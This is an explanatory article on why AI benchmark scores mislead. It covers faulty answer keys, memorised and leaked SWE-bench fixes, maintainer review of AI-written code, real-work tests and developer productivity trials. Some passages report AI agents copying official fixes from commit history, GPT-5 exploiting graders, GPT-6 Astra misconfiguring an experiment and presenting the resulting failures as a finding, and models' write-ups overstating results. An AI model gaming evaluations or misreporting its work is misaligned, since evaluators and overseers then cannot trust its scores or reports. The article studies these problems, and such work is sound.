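Here Δ is the gap in scores among the top five models, and SE is the standard error of that gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance. If the gap is twice its standard error, S is about 0.02, which counts as low saturation. If the gap is a quarter of its standard error, S is 0.94, which counts as very high saturation.

Suppose a test has 500 questions and the answer key is wrong on 15 of them. Model A answers 97% of the sound questions correctly and model B answers 99%, so B makes a third as many mistakes. Both models also answer the 15 faulty questions correctly but are marked wrong. A therefore scores about 470 out of 500, or 94%, and B scores about 480, or 96%. Judging by these scores, B makes two-thirds as many mistakes as A, which is only half of the real reduction. The 2-point difference also has a margin of error of about 2.7 points if the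 two results are treated as independent, so a reader could not be sure that B is better.

Faulty grading can lower the highest achievable score much further. Schaeffer and colleagues found a bug in a widely used testing program that gave MATH's own reference solutions a score of about 70%. Until the developers corrected it in August 2025, a model that had solved every problem could have appeared to have much room for improvement.

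Leaks distort rankings most when scores are this close. Suppose model C is no better than A but has memorised the answers to the 15 faulty questions, including the wrong ones. It scores 485 out of 500, or 97%, and ranks above B.

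## Audits of answer keys and graders, with expert review of passing code

Real exams can have more faulty questions than the 3% in that example. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. Some questions had the wrong answer in the key, and others had two right options or none. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.

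Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 questions. Leading models scored at most 60% on all 100 but around 90% on the 43 sound ones. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to a tie for first when the team dropped the faulty questions, although it had been only three questions behind the leader. In law and formal logic, some models matched the answer key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the key. The law results may have another explanation, because some questions don't say which country's law applies, and an answer based on US law will still match the key.

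*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced an exam of 2,500 questions meant to be hard even for the best models. Selecting questions that models get wrong also selects questions with wrong keys, because correct answers to those are marked as failures. The research organisation FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and concluded that the published literature contradicts about 29% of the answers or shows them to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully. Phan and colleagues estimated a lower rate of expert disagreement, at 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The rate was 25% with a single reviewer, so the estimate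 depends partly on how many people have to agree that an answer is wrong.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba later reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026). They approved 668 questions as written and 1,143 after repairs, but could not settle the other 689. One chemistry question used incorrect molecular masses, so its equations had no solution. On the corrected exam, seven models scored roughly 8 to 12 percentage points higher. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 33.4% to 43.3%. Some of the gain could be circular, because the team used AI models to flag suspicious questions and suggest repairs. This may have moved the key towards answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

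### How a bug report becomes a test item

Programs that grade code have similar faults, and the best-documented ones are in SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) built this benchmark from the public records of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Users who find a bug or want a feature open an "issue" describing it. A developer may then submit a pull request with new code and, often, new tests for it.

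The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the developer's fix. A pull request could become a task if at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it. This left 2,294 tasks.

For each task, a model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code without seeing the tests. The grader then runs the tests that the fix should make pass, along with older tests (a median of 51) that check whether everything else still works. The model fails the task if any test fails. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

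The method is inexpensive and uses real problems, but developers write tests to check one particular fix, and those tests may depend on details that another good fix would not share. The fixes are also public, so they can end up in training data. Jimenez and colleagues checked for this by comparing results on tasks from before and after 2023 and found little difference for most models. However, no model solved more than about 5% of the tasks, even when given the files to edit, so a leak would have been hard to detect.

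### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI tried to remove the faulty tasks in 2024. It had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three per task, and released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon began quoting scores on this version whenever they launched a model. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores and, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), asked other developers to do the same.

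The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a working solution failed if it used a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description. One pull request had fixed three problems with a mathematical function, but the task described only one of them and the tests covered all three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

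The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where flaws are likely to be concentrated. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. That limit would explain much of the slowdown, but models had been passing some of the flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible.

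One explanation is that the models had seen the answers. On a task from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, which a model could learn from the release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, over as many as 15 turns, to test what they could recall. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini produced the new line of code and its position in the file.

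This is strong evidence that the companies' training data included some of the tasks. It is weaker evidence of how much the scores were inflated, because OpenAI published examples but no count. The questioner had also seen the original fix, although a second AI judge checked that it had not revealed too much.

### The replacement lasted five months

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports that the benchmark uses professional projects under "copyleft" licences, which its makers expected companies to avoid using as training data for legal reasons. The benchmark also includes private code bought from startups, and its tasks require changes to several files. People checked and supplemented every task description.

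On the 731 public tasks, the best models' score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited these tasks in July 2026 and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then examined those tasks by running tests and reading the projects' code, and a researcher made the final decisions, marking 200 as broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and marked 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

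The two reviews overlapped a good deal because both began with the same 286 tasks. Neither covered the other 445, so the totals leave out any flaws the filter missed there.

OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds. Three of them (over-strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions) lower scores because they can make a model fail after doing what the task asked. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description called for one space and the hidden test expected two. The fourth kind, low-coverage tests, raises scores because an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all the public tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

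Memorised fixes also raise scores, and they help most on tasks that are otherwise unfair, as with a faulty answer key. A model that has memorised the original code can reproduce details such as the function name `get_annotation` or the use of two spaces.

### What a score of 80.3% implies

Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. Nobody outside the company can therefore rescore the models on the sound tasks alone, but some limits can be inferred from OpenAI's totals. OpenAI did not report the figures below, which treat 80.3% as 587 passes out of 731.

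| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Highest score without passing any broken task | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Fewest broken tasks the top model must have passed | 56 | 105 |
| Lowest possible score on the other tasks | 72.9% | 70.1% |

The score of 80.3% is higher than a model could get by solving every sound task and failing every broken one. On the engineers' count, the model must have passed at least 587 − 482 = 105 broken tasks. Low-coverage tests can account for some of these, because they are easy to pass. But the engineers listed low coverage as the main problem in only about 69 tasks, which leaves at least 36 passes on tasks broken mainly in some other way. On the agents' count, the equivalent figure is 26.

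Those passes could have come from memory, copying or lucky guesses about what the tests required. Some tasks may also be less broken than the reviewers thought, since a test can be unfair in principle and still accept the solution most programmers would write.

The last row of the table matters more for judging ability. The model solved only 70% to 73% of the fair tasks if it passed every broken one, and all of them if it passed as few broken ones as possible. The published score is compatible with any result in that range. Even a score on the fair tasks alone would overstate the model's ability if it had memorised some of the fixes.

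### Copied fixes and exploited graders

A model working as an agent can also look up the answer during the test. An open-source project normally comes with its commit history, a record of every change to the code. If the test setup includes later changes, the official fix may be among them. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 after finding that some models had copied fixes this way.

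The firm replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test, DeepSWE, and the ranking changed. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the index's other tests. Copying can change rankings because it depends on how a particular agent behaves, whereas leaked exam questions seem to have raised most models' scores by similar amounts and left the rankings nearly unchanged.

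METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found copying in a small experiment described in its *Research Update* (2025). In several runs, the agent found the human developer's solution on GitHub, and the researchers excluded those runs from their results. They also checked whether the agent had cheated by writing code that recognised the test cases and returned the expected answers without solving the problem. They found no such code, which is unsurprising because the agent could not see the tests.

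METR also found cheating when it evaluated GPT-5 before its release. An AI system that read the model's reasoning detected many cases, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A pass gained by exploiting the grader is not evidence of the ability the test is meant to measure, although finding the loophole may take considerable skill.

Ganhotra notes that OpenAI put an asterisk on GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score because of evidence of memorisation, and that Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. He argues that every published score should come with an audit trail, including the results of any manual review, the hidden requirements in the tests and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. He would apply the same rule to the private benchmarks that companies now quote in their announcements and that outsiders can't check.

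### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even a perfect set of tests checks only whether code works. Maintainers also want code that is easy to read, follows the project's conventions and comes with its own documentation and tests.

In 2025, METR compared test results with expert review on 18 real tasks from two large projects, which it had also used in its trial with experienced developers. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of its pull requests and judged that none could be merged as is. Four of the 15 had passed every test, and the staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make those four acceptable. The original developers had averaged 1.3 hours per task, so the agent's work could still have saved time. But the staff were not maintainers of these projects,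 and their estimates are rough.

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The code came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each pull request, and they decided whether to accept it or request changes, much as they would in their normal work.

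Maintainers sometimes turn down good code, so a raw acceptance rate would make the models look too bad. To measure this, METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human-written fixes, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%:

adjusted rate = model's acceptance rate / human acceptance rate.

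Maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes, so a model whose solutions they would accept 34% of the time has an adjusted rate of 34 / 68 = 50%. The automated scores need no adjustment because all the human fixes pass the tests. If the model's automated score were 74%, the gap would be 24 points, which was the average gap in the study. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 35 points.

Roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after the adjustment. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which a developer could often fix quickly. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem in the issue, and the tests missed these errors. GPT-5's code was noticeably worse than the Anthropic models' code.

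The gap greatly changes estimates of how long a task AI can complete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of passing the tests on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but an even chance of having its code accepted by maintainers only on tasks that take about 8 minutes. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks. It also found signs that automated scores were rising faster than acceptance rates, by 9.6 points a year, but that result was not significant at the usual 5% level and shrank when METR counted only the best model at each point.

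Each model had one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR did not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thought that better prompting could probably fix many of the problems. If so, the study showed a failure to draw out the models' ability more than a lack of it. A company that gives an agent its style guide and lets it answer review comments should expect a smaller gap.

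The review also differed from normal practice in ways that could favour either the models or the humans. The maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. They may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which would have raised the human rate. The study covered three Python projects and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it does not measure the gap for the models of late 2026.

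METR's main analysis also assumed that maintainers would reject any code that failed the tests, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct work. METR checked this assumption on a small set of failed solutions and found that maintainers would have accepted a solution for only 1 of 27 issues. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI looked at the hardest tasks and asked whether a correct solution could fail, while METR asked whether particular failed solutions were good enough to merge. However, the 27 issues were not chosen at random, and they are too few to rule out an acceptance rate several times higher.

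For the models METR studied, the automated score overestimated how much of their code a project would accept without revision. OpenAI found that some tests were too strict, but to cancel out a 24-point gap, such tests would have to reject far more good code than METR's check suggests.

Some newer benchmarks try to build maintainers' standards into the grader. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 change requests specifically for testing AI, each with a grader that gives partial credit and blocks solutions with faults that would make a maintainer refuse to merge them. Each grader had to give the reference solution full marks and the unchanged code zero. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader also had to classify deliberately lazy or adversarial solutions correctly.

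Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The scores include partial credit, so 67.3% does not mean that Opus completed two-thirds of the tasks. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full marks in all five of its runs. Pigott chose tasks that were hard for current models, so the scores do not indicate how often these models succeed at ordinary programming. To limit leaks, 76 of the tasks remain private.

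## Tests built from real work assignments

In METR's study, maintainers judged AI-written code much as they would judge a colleague's. Other researchers have run similar tests outside software. They give an AI agent the instructions and files from a job that someone was paid to do, then have experts judge whether the result is good enough to use.

Benchmarks built from real work assignments avoid having to show that exam questions resemble work. Their results still depend heavily on which jobs the makers include, how much they explain, and what they count as good enough. On the best-known tests, leading systems' results have ranged from 2.5% to parity with professionals.

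### Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, gave six leading models 11 tasks drawn from its own work in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about the same context as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

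Epoch graded the models' work with rubrics, which list what the work has to get right, and applied the same standard it uses for employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Epoch would have rejected the same work from an employee or sent it back for revision.

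In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others on Epoch's work. Again, none met the employee standard, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174, compared with 166 for Fable 5.1. A model can, however, improve a good deal on these work tasks and still fall short of the employee standard.

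In the October test, the best models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, but worse on work that needed judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, where Epoch's designer had made a simple one. The first mistake is more worrying because it is harder to notice than a cluttered chart. A reader would have to check the experiment's settings to discover that the finding was false.

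Hong and colleagues warn that 65% does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier items. They also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If the chart task had stayed in as a twelfth task and received full marks, an average of 65% on the other eleven would have risen only to about 68%, but one task in twelve would have met the standard instead of none. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, its test will keep showing failure no matter how much of Epoch's work the models take over.

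### Inventing a training method

Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested a harder kind of research. In this Epoch study from October, models tried to invent a method of training AI as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. They could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Owen compared the improvement from each model's method with the improvement from the human one:

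share of the gain = (model's method − starting point) / (human method − starting point).

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain over ordinary training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. For example, if ordinary training scored 50 and the human method scored 60, 15% of the gain would mean a score of 51.5.

Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are better evidence of a model's ability to apply a published idea than to invent one.

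The models' write-ups also overstated their results, which would have misled a manager or grader who read nothing else. Owen avoided this problem by measuring the gains directly. GPT-6 Astra's false finding in the staff tasks was a similar failure. Both failures suggest that someone has to check an AI researcher's experiments as well as its conclusions.

The human baseline was a high bar because it consisted of published methods. Researchers try many ideas, and the successful ones become well known, so a published method is usually better than what a typical researcher would produce in one project. To compare the models with individual researchers, Epoch would have to give several people the same starting point and budget as the models.

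### Freelance projects, office work and industry assignments

The Remote Labor Index, released in 2025, consists of 240 freelance projects from 23 fields. Human graders compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a client would accept it as commissioned work. The best of six agents succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 5%, which is too wide to rank the agents reliably when all of them scored so low. In 46% of the failures the work fell below a professional standard, and in 36% it was incomplete or malformed. The agents included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now several generations old.

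The result was very different on OpenAI's GDPval, in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one. The tasks come from 44 occupations, according to *ShellBench* (2026), which introduces a rival test. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched the professionals soon after GDPval's release, and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better still.

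Parity on a preference test means that experts prefer the model's work about as often as the professional's, not that the work is safe to use. Suppose experts prefer the model's work on 50 of 100 tasks, but on ten of the others its work contains an error that would cost a client money. Those ten count the same as ten that were slightly less well written.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a third test, which has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. A team led from the University of California, Berkeley, collected the tasks with help from more than 250 professionals, whom it asked for projects that had taken them days or weeks. An agent works on a remote computer with the software already installed and saves its work in a folder. A program then compares the work with a reference that the agent can't see, or checks it against a rubric. To limit leaks, the team published only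 150 of the tasks.

The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, completed 26.2% of the tasks and 8.6% of those in the hardest group, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026). The same combination had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 failed every task in the hardest group. Extra computing did not reliably help. One run used $630 worth and succeeded only 2.9% of the time. PYMNTS gives the average across all agents on the hardest group as 2.6%, while Sun and colleagues give it as below 1% in their summary.

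Those agents are also out of date. Most tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* require an agent to operate desktop programs, and newer models are better at this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Today's best agents would probably beat 26.2% on *Agents' Last Exam*, but a gain on OSWorld can't show by how much.

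| Test | Who or what grades | What the figure counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | People | Projects a client would accept | 2.5% (2025) |
| GDPval | Experts, without knowing who did the work | How often experts prefer the model's work | Parity with professionals (by February 2026) |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | A program | Tasks completed in full | 26.2% (mid-2026) |
| Epoch's staff tasks | Epoch, with rubrics | Rubric items met | 65%, with no task up to standard (October 2026) |

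### Why the results are so far apart

Part of the spread in scores comes from what counts as a pass. Epoch's 65% is based on rubric items, and the same work scores zero if only finished tasks count. The two figures can differ widely when tasks have many requirements. *ShellBench* describes a benchmark, MKA, with 14,284 pass/fail criteria for 200 tasks, or about 71 per task. If a model met each criterion 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 71 on only 0.98⁷¹, or 24%, of tasks. Real mistakes tend to cluster in the same tasks, so the share of perfect products would be higher, but a system can still meet nearly all the criteria and finish few tasks.

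Longer tasks have a similar effect because they give an agent more chances to go wrong. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, experienced professionals estimated that the tasks would take them one to two hours. The projects in *Agents' Last Exam* took days or weeks. An agent that misreads a spreadsheet early in a long project can base the rest of its work on the mistake.

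The completeness of the instructions probably matters as much. Sun and colleagues did not accept a task until its author had specified the input files, the software, the product and the grading method, with AI tools to help fill the gaps. Few clients give such complete instructions. Epoch AI argues that benchmarks generally favour "clean" tasks with a definite end, and that this is why parity on GDPval did not bring large economic effects. This is plausible, but the lack of large effects is weak evidence for it, because companies would need time to adopt even a perfect system.

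The type of grader also limits which work a test can include. A program can only grade work that has something definite to check, so Sun and colleagues give "design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task. They would accept a task to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. But clients seldom pay a game designer to copy a game exactly. Epoch's models did worst on open-ended work, so a test that leaves it out may overestimate them. Program graders can also underestimate models, as in the SWE-bench audits, which found tests that rejected working code. Sun and colleagues had experts check that each grader was neither too narrow nor too lenient, but this may not catch every fault, since OpenAI's engineers had also screened SWE-bench Verified.

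Nobody has taken one set of tasks and varied the length, instructions, pass mark and grader one at a time. The tests also used different models from different months, so it is impossible to say how much each factor contributes. Together, these differences could easily explain why systems of roughly the same generation did so well on GDPval and so badly on the Remote Labor Index.

### Which jobs the tests cover

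Even a well-made test shows little about jobs it leaves out. Sun and colleagues used an AI model to help map 16 earlier benchmarks onto 55 fields, and found that none of the benchmarks had tasks in 13 of the fields. They based the fields on the US government's classification of occupations and left out sectors whose main work isn't digital. Because the team drew up the fields for its own benchmark, the comparison favours that benchmark.

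*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) independently reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that benchmarks neglect management and law, although much of the work in these fields is digital and they account for a disproportionate share of capital. Benchmarks also concentrate on a few skills, such as finding information and working with computers, and give too little weight to dealing with other people. Software-generated tasks tended to be simpler than those people wrote for GDPval and similar tests.

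Some of those who point out the gaps have a commercial interest in doing so. Mercor, which mapped 29 benchmarks onto US occupations in October 2026, recruits professionals to produce training data and tests for AI developers, and it made the *APEX-Agents* benchmark. Its business benefits from a finding that existing tests miss much of the economy. That doesn't make the finding wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to studies from groups that don't sell tests.

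Researchers also disagree about what a test should represent. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object that GDPval and *Agents' Last Exam* choose fields by their share of the economy or from a list of occupations. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 areas where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection is reasonable for tracking the most expensive models, which would be a waste of money on many ordinary tasks. Estimating how many office jobs AI could do requires the broader sample, and neither kind of score can replace the other.

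### One attempt, missing context and the employer's standard

All these tests can also understate how well a system would do in use. Epoch's models, like those in METR's review, had one attempt and no feedback. Epoch had tried feedback on a small scale in February 2026, when its researcher Anson Ho set out to automate three of his own tasks. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 the data for an article he had already written and asked for a new version. The first draft had no graphs and omitted some of the survey questions it was meant to cover. After two rounds of feedback totalling about forty comments, the draft had graphs and links but also new errors, and Ho concluded that starting again would be easier. This is one article and an old model, but it shows that feedback is not always enough to fix a poor draft.

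Ho thought part of the problem was that the model didn't know his preferences as a writer, which he had never fully written down. Epoch's later test came closer to normal working conditions by giving models what a new employee would receive. But new employees also learn a great deal in their first months from colleagues' corrections and from watching how things are done. An agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones can't learn this way. A company might get much better work from the same model if it spent a few weeks writing down its unwritten rules.

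An agent's results also depend on the software around the model. Sun and colleagues note that agents such as Codex and Claude Code were built around the command line, so the team had to add a way for them to see and operate a screen. Some failures may be due to that addition and not to the model. In Ho's test, Claude's browser extension struggled to copy an article from one website to another, and ChatGPT's browser copied the text but invented the footnotes. With better tools, the same models might have copied both the text and the footnotes correctly.

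The employer's standard is harder to judge. Epoch would reject or revise any product that missed part of its rubric, but it would probably revise many employees' first drafts too. When METR's maintainers reviewed code, they accepted 68% of the human fixes. Epoch's test would be more informative if its staff also did the tasks in one attempt and had their work graded blind. If their first drafts averaged 80%, a model's score of 65% would look much less like a failure.

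For other uses, a single attempt is too lenient a test. An employer who lets an agent work unsupervised needs it to succeed nearly every time. *APEX-Agents* therefore reports how often an agent succeeds in one attempt and how often it succeeds in all of eight. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time will succeed in all eight only 0.7⁸, or about 6%, of the time.

Work that fails the standard can still be worth having if checking and correcting it takes less time than doing the job from scratch. Ho's article did not meet that condition. Hong and colleagues say such drafts can help, but that a person still has to find and fix each mistake. A rubric score doesn't measure how long that takes.

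## Randomized trials with software developers

Researchers can test whether AI saves time, even after people have checked and corrected its work, by timing the same kind of work with and without it. When METR did this with experienced programmers in early 2025, they were slower when they could use AI but believed afterwards that they had been faster. Other trials have found productivity gains. By early 2026, programmers relied on AI so much that METR had trouble repeating its experiment.

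### METR's trial in early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it, and the project had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, split them where possible into tasks of two hours or less, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI.

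A computer then decided at random, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI on that task. Developers could use any AI tool or none on 136 tasks, and no generative AI on the other 110. When AI was allowed, most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They usually recorded their screens, and they reported their hours, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour. Because each developer's own tasks were divided at random, differences in skill between developers could not easily bias the comparison.

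The effect of AI is the relative change in average time per task:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

METR also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' prediction | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% |
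| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought it had taken 80. They misjudged the AI's effect even though their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

The 95% confidence interval for the measured change runs from +2% to +39%. This is strong evidence against the large savings everyone had predicted, but weaker evidence that AI slowed the developers down, since the lower end is close to zero. The simple averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. Adjusting for this reduced the estimate to 19%.

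### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations, using the recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other nine.

Two of the five were about the AI's work. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated, and they had already spent time on many of the ones they rejected. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded everything and did it by hand. More than half of the developers (56%) said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted. Developers also reported that the tools did worse in large, complex projects, sometimes editing unrelated parts of the code.

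Two more factors in the slowdown involved what the developers already knew. AI slowed them down more on tasks they rated as familiar, and they knew things about their projects that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because older software depended on it. The tools could help a good deal on unfamiliar work. A developer who had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when code changes, thought AI had saved three hours on one task.

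The fifth explanation is over-optimism. The developers were free to ignore the AI, so in principle it should not have made them slower. They apparently kept using it because they believed it was helping. Some also said working with AI took less effort, which would be a sensible reason to use it even if the work took longer.

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although 93% had used chatbots or similar tools. Those who had used Cursor were slowed down by a similar amount, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This makes inexperience a less likely explanation for the slowdown, though months of practice might still help. The developers also used relatively little computing per task, so a setup that got more out of the models might have produced better code.

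Sample size is a more serious limitation. The 246 tasks came from only 16 developers, and the comparisons between smaller groups, including the one about Cursor experience, are too imprecise to support firm conclusions. The developers were also not typical, because METR chose experts working on old, large projects with strict standards. Becker and colleagues say the results are consistent with large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code. The trial showed that a model that did well on coding benchmarks could fail to save experts time, but it did not show how common this was.

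### When a good model slows an expert down

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a task takes a developer T hours without AI. Using AI costs r hours of prompting and review, and its output is usable with probability p. If the output is unusable, the developer does the task by hand. The expected time with AI is then

r + (1 − p)T,

which is less than T only if

p > r / T.

The table applies this to two imaginary developers whose AI succeeds 70% of the time. The expert can do the task alone in an hour, but needs 45 minutes to explain the project's unwritten rules to the AI and check every line it writes. The newcomer needs three hours to do the task alone and an hour to use the AI.

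| | Expert | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI (T) | 60 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Prompting and review (r) | 45 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Success rate needed to break even (r / T) | 75% | 33% |
| Expected time at a 70% success rate | 63 minutes | 114 minutes |

The same AI slows the expert down by 5% and saves the newcomer 37% of their time. A higher success rate would help, and so would faster checking. If the expert could check the output in 15 minutes instead of 45, a 25% success rate would be enough to break even.

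A coding benchmark can at best estimate how often an AI produces a usable solution. It doesn't measure how long prompting and review take, or how quickly the user could do the work alone. Its estimate may also be too high, because METR's maintainer review found that about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged.

The model leaves out a lot, including that AI output is often partly usable and that a failed attempt can teach the developer something or introduce a bug. A developer who does other work while the AI runs should count only the time spent attending to it, which makes r smaller. The model also assumes that the developer always tries the AI. A developer who knew p, r and T would skip it whenever it wasn't worth trying, so a persistent slowdown suggests that people misjudge at least one of the three or care about something besides time.

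### Trials that found gains

Earlier trials had given much more favourable results. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to write a simple web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as the programmer types, finished 55.8% faster than those without it. Most of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. The task also suited the AI, because its training data probably contained many simple web servers.

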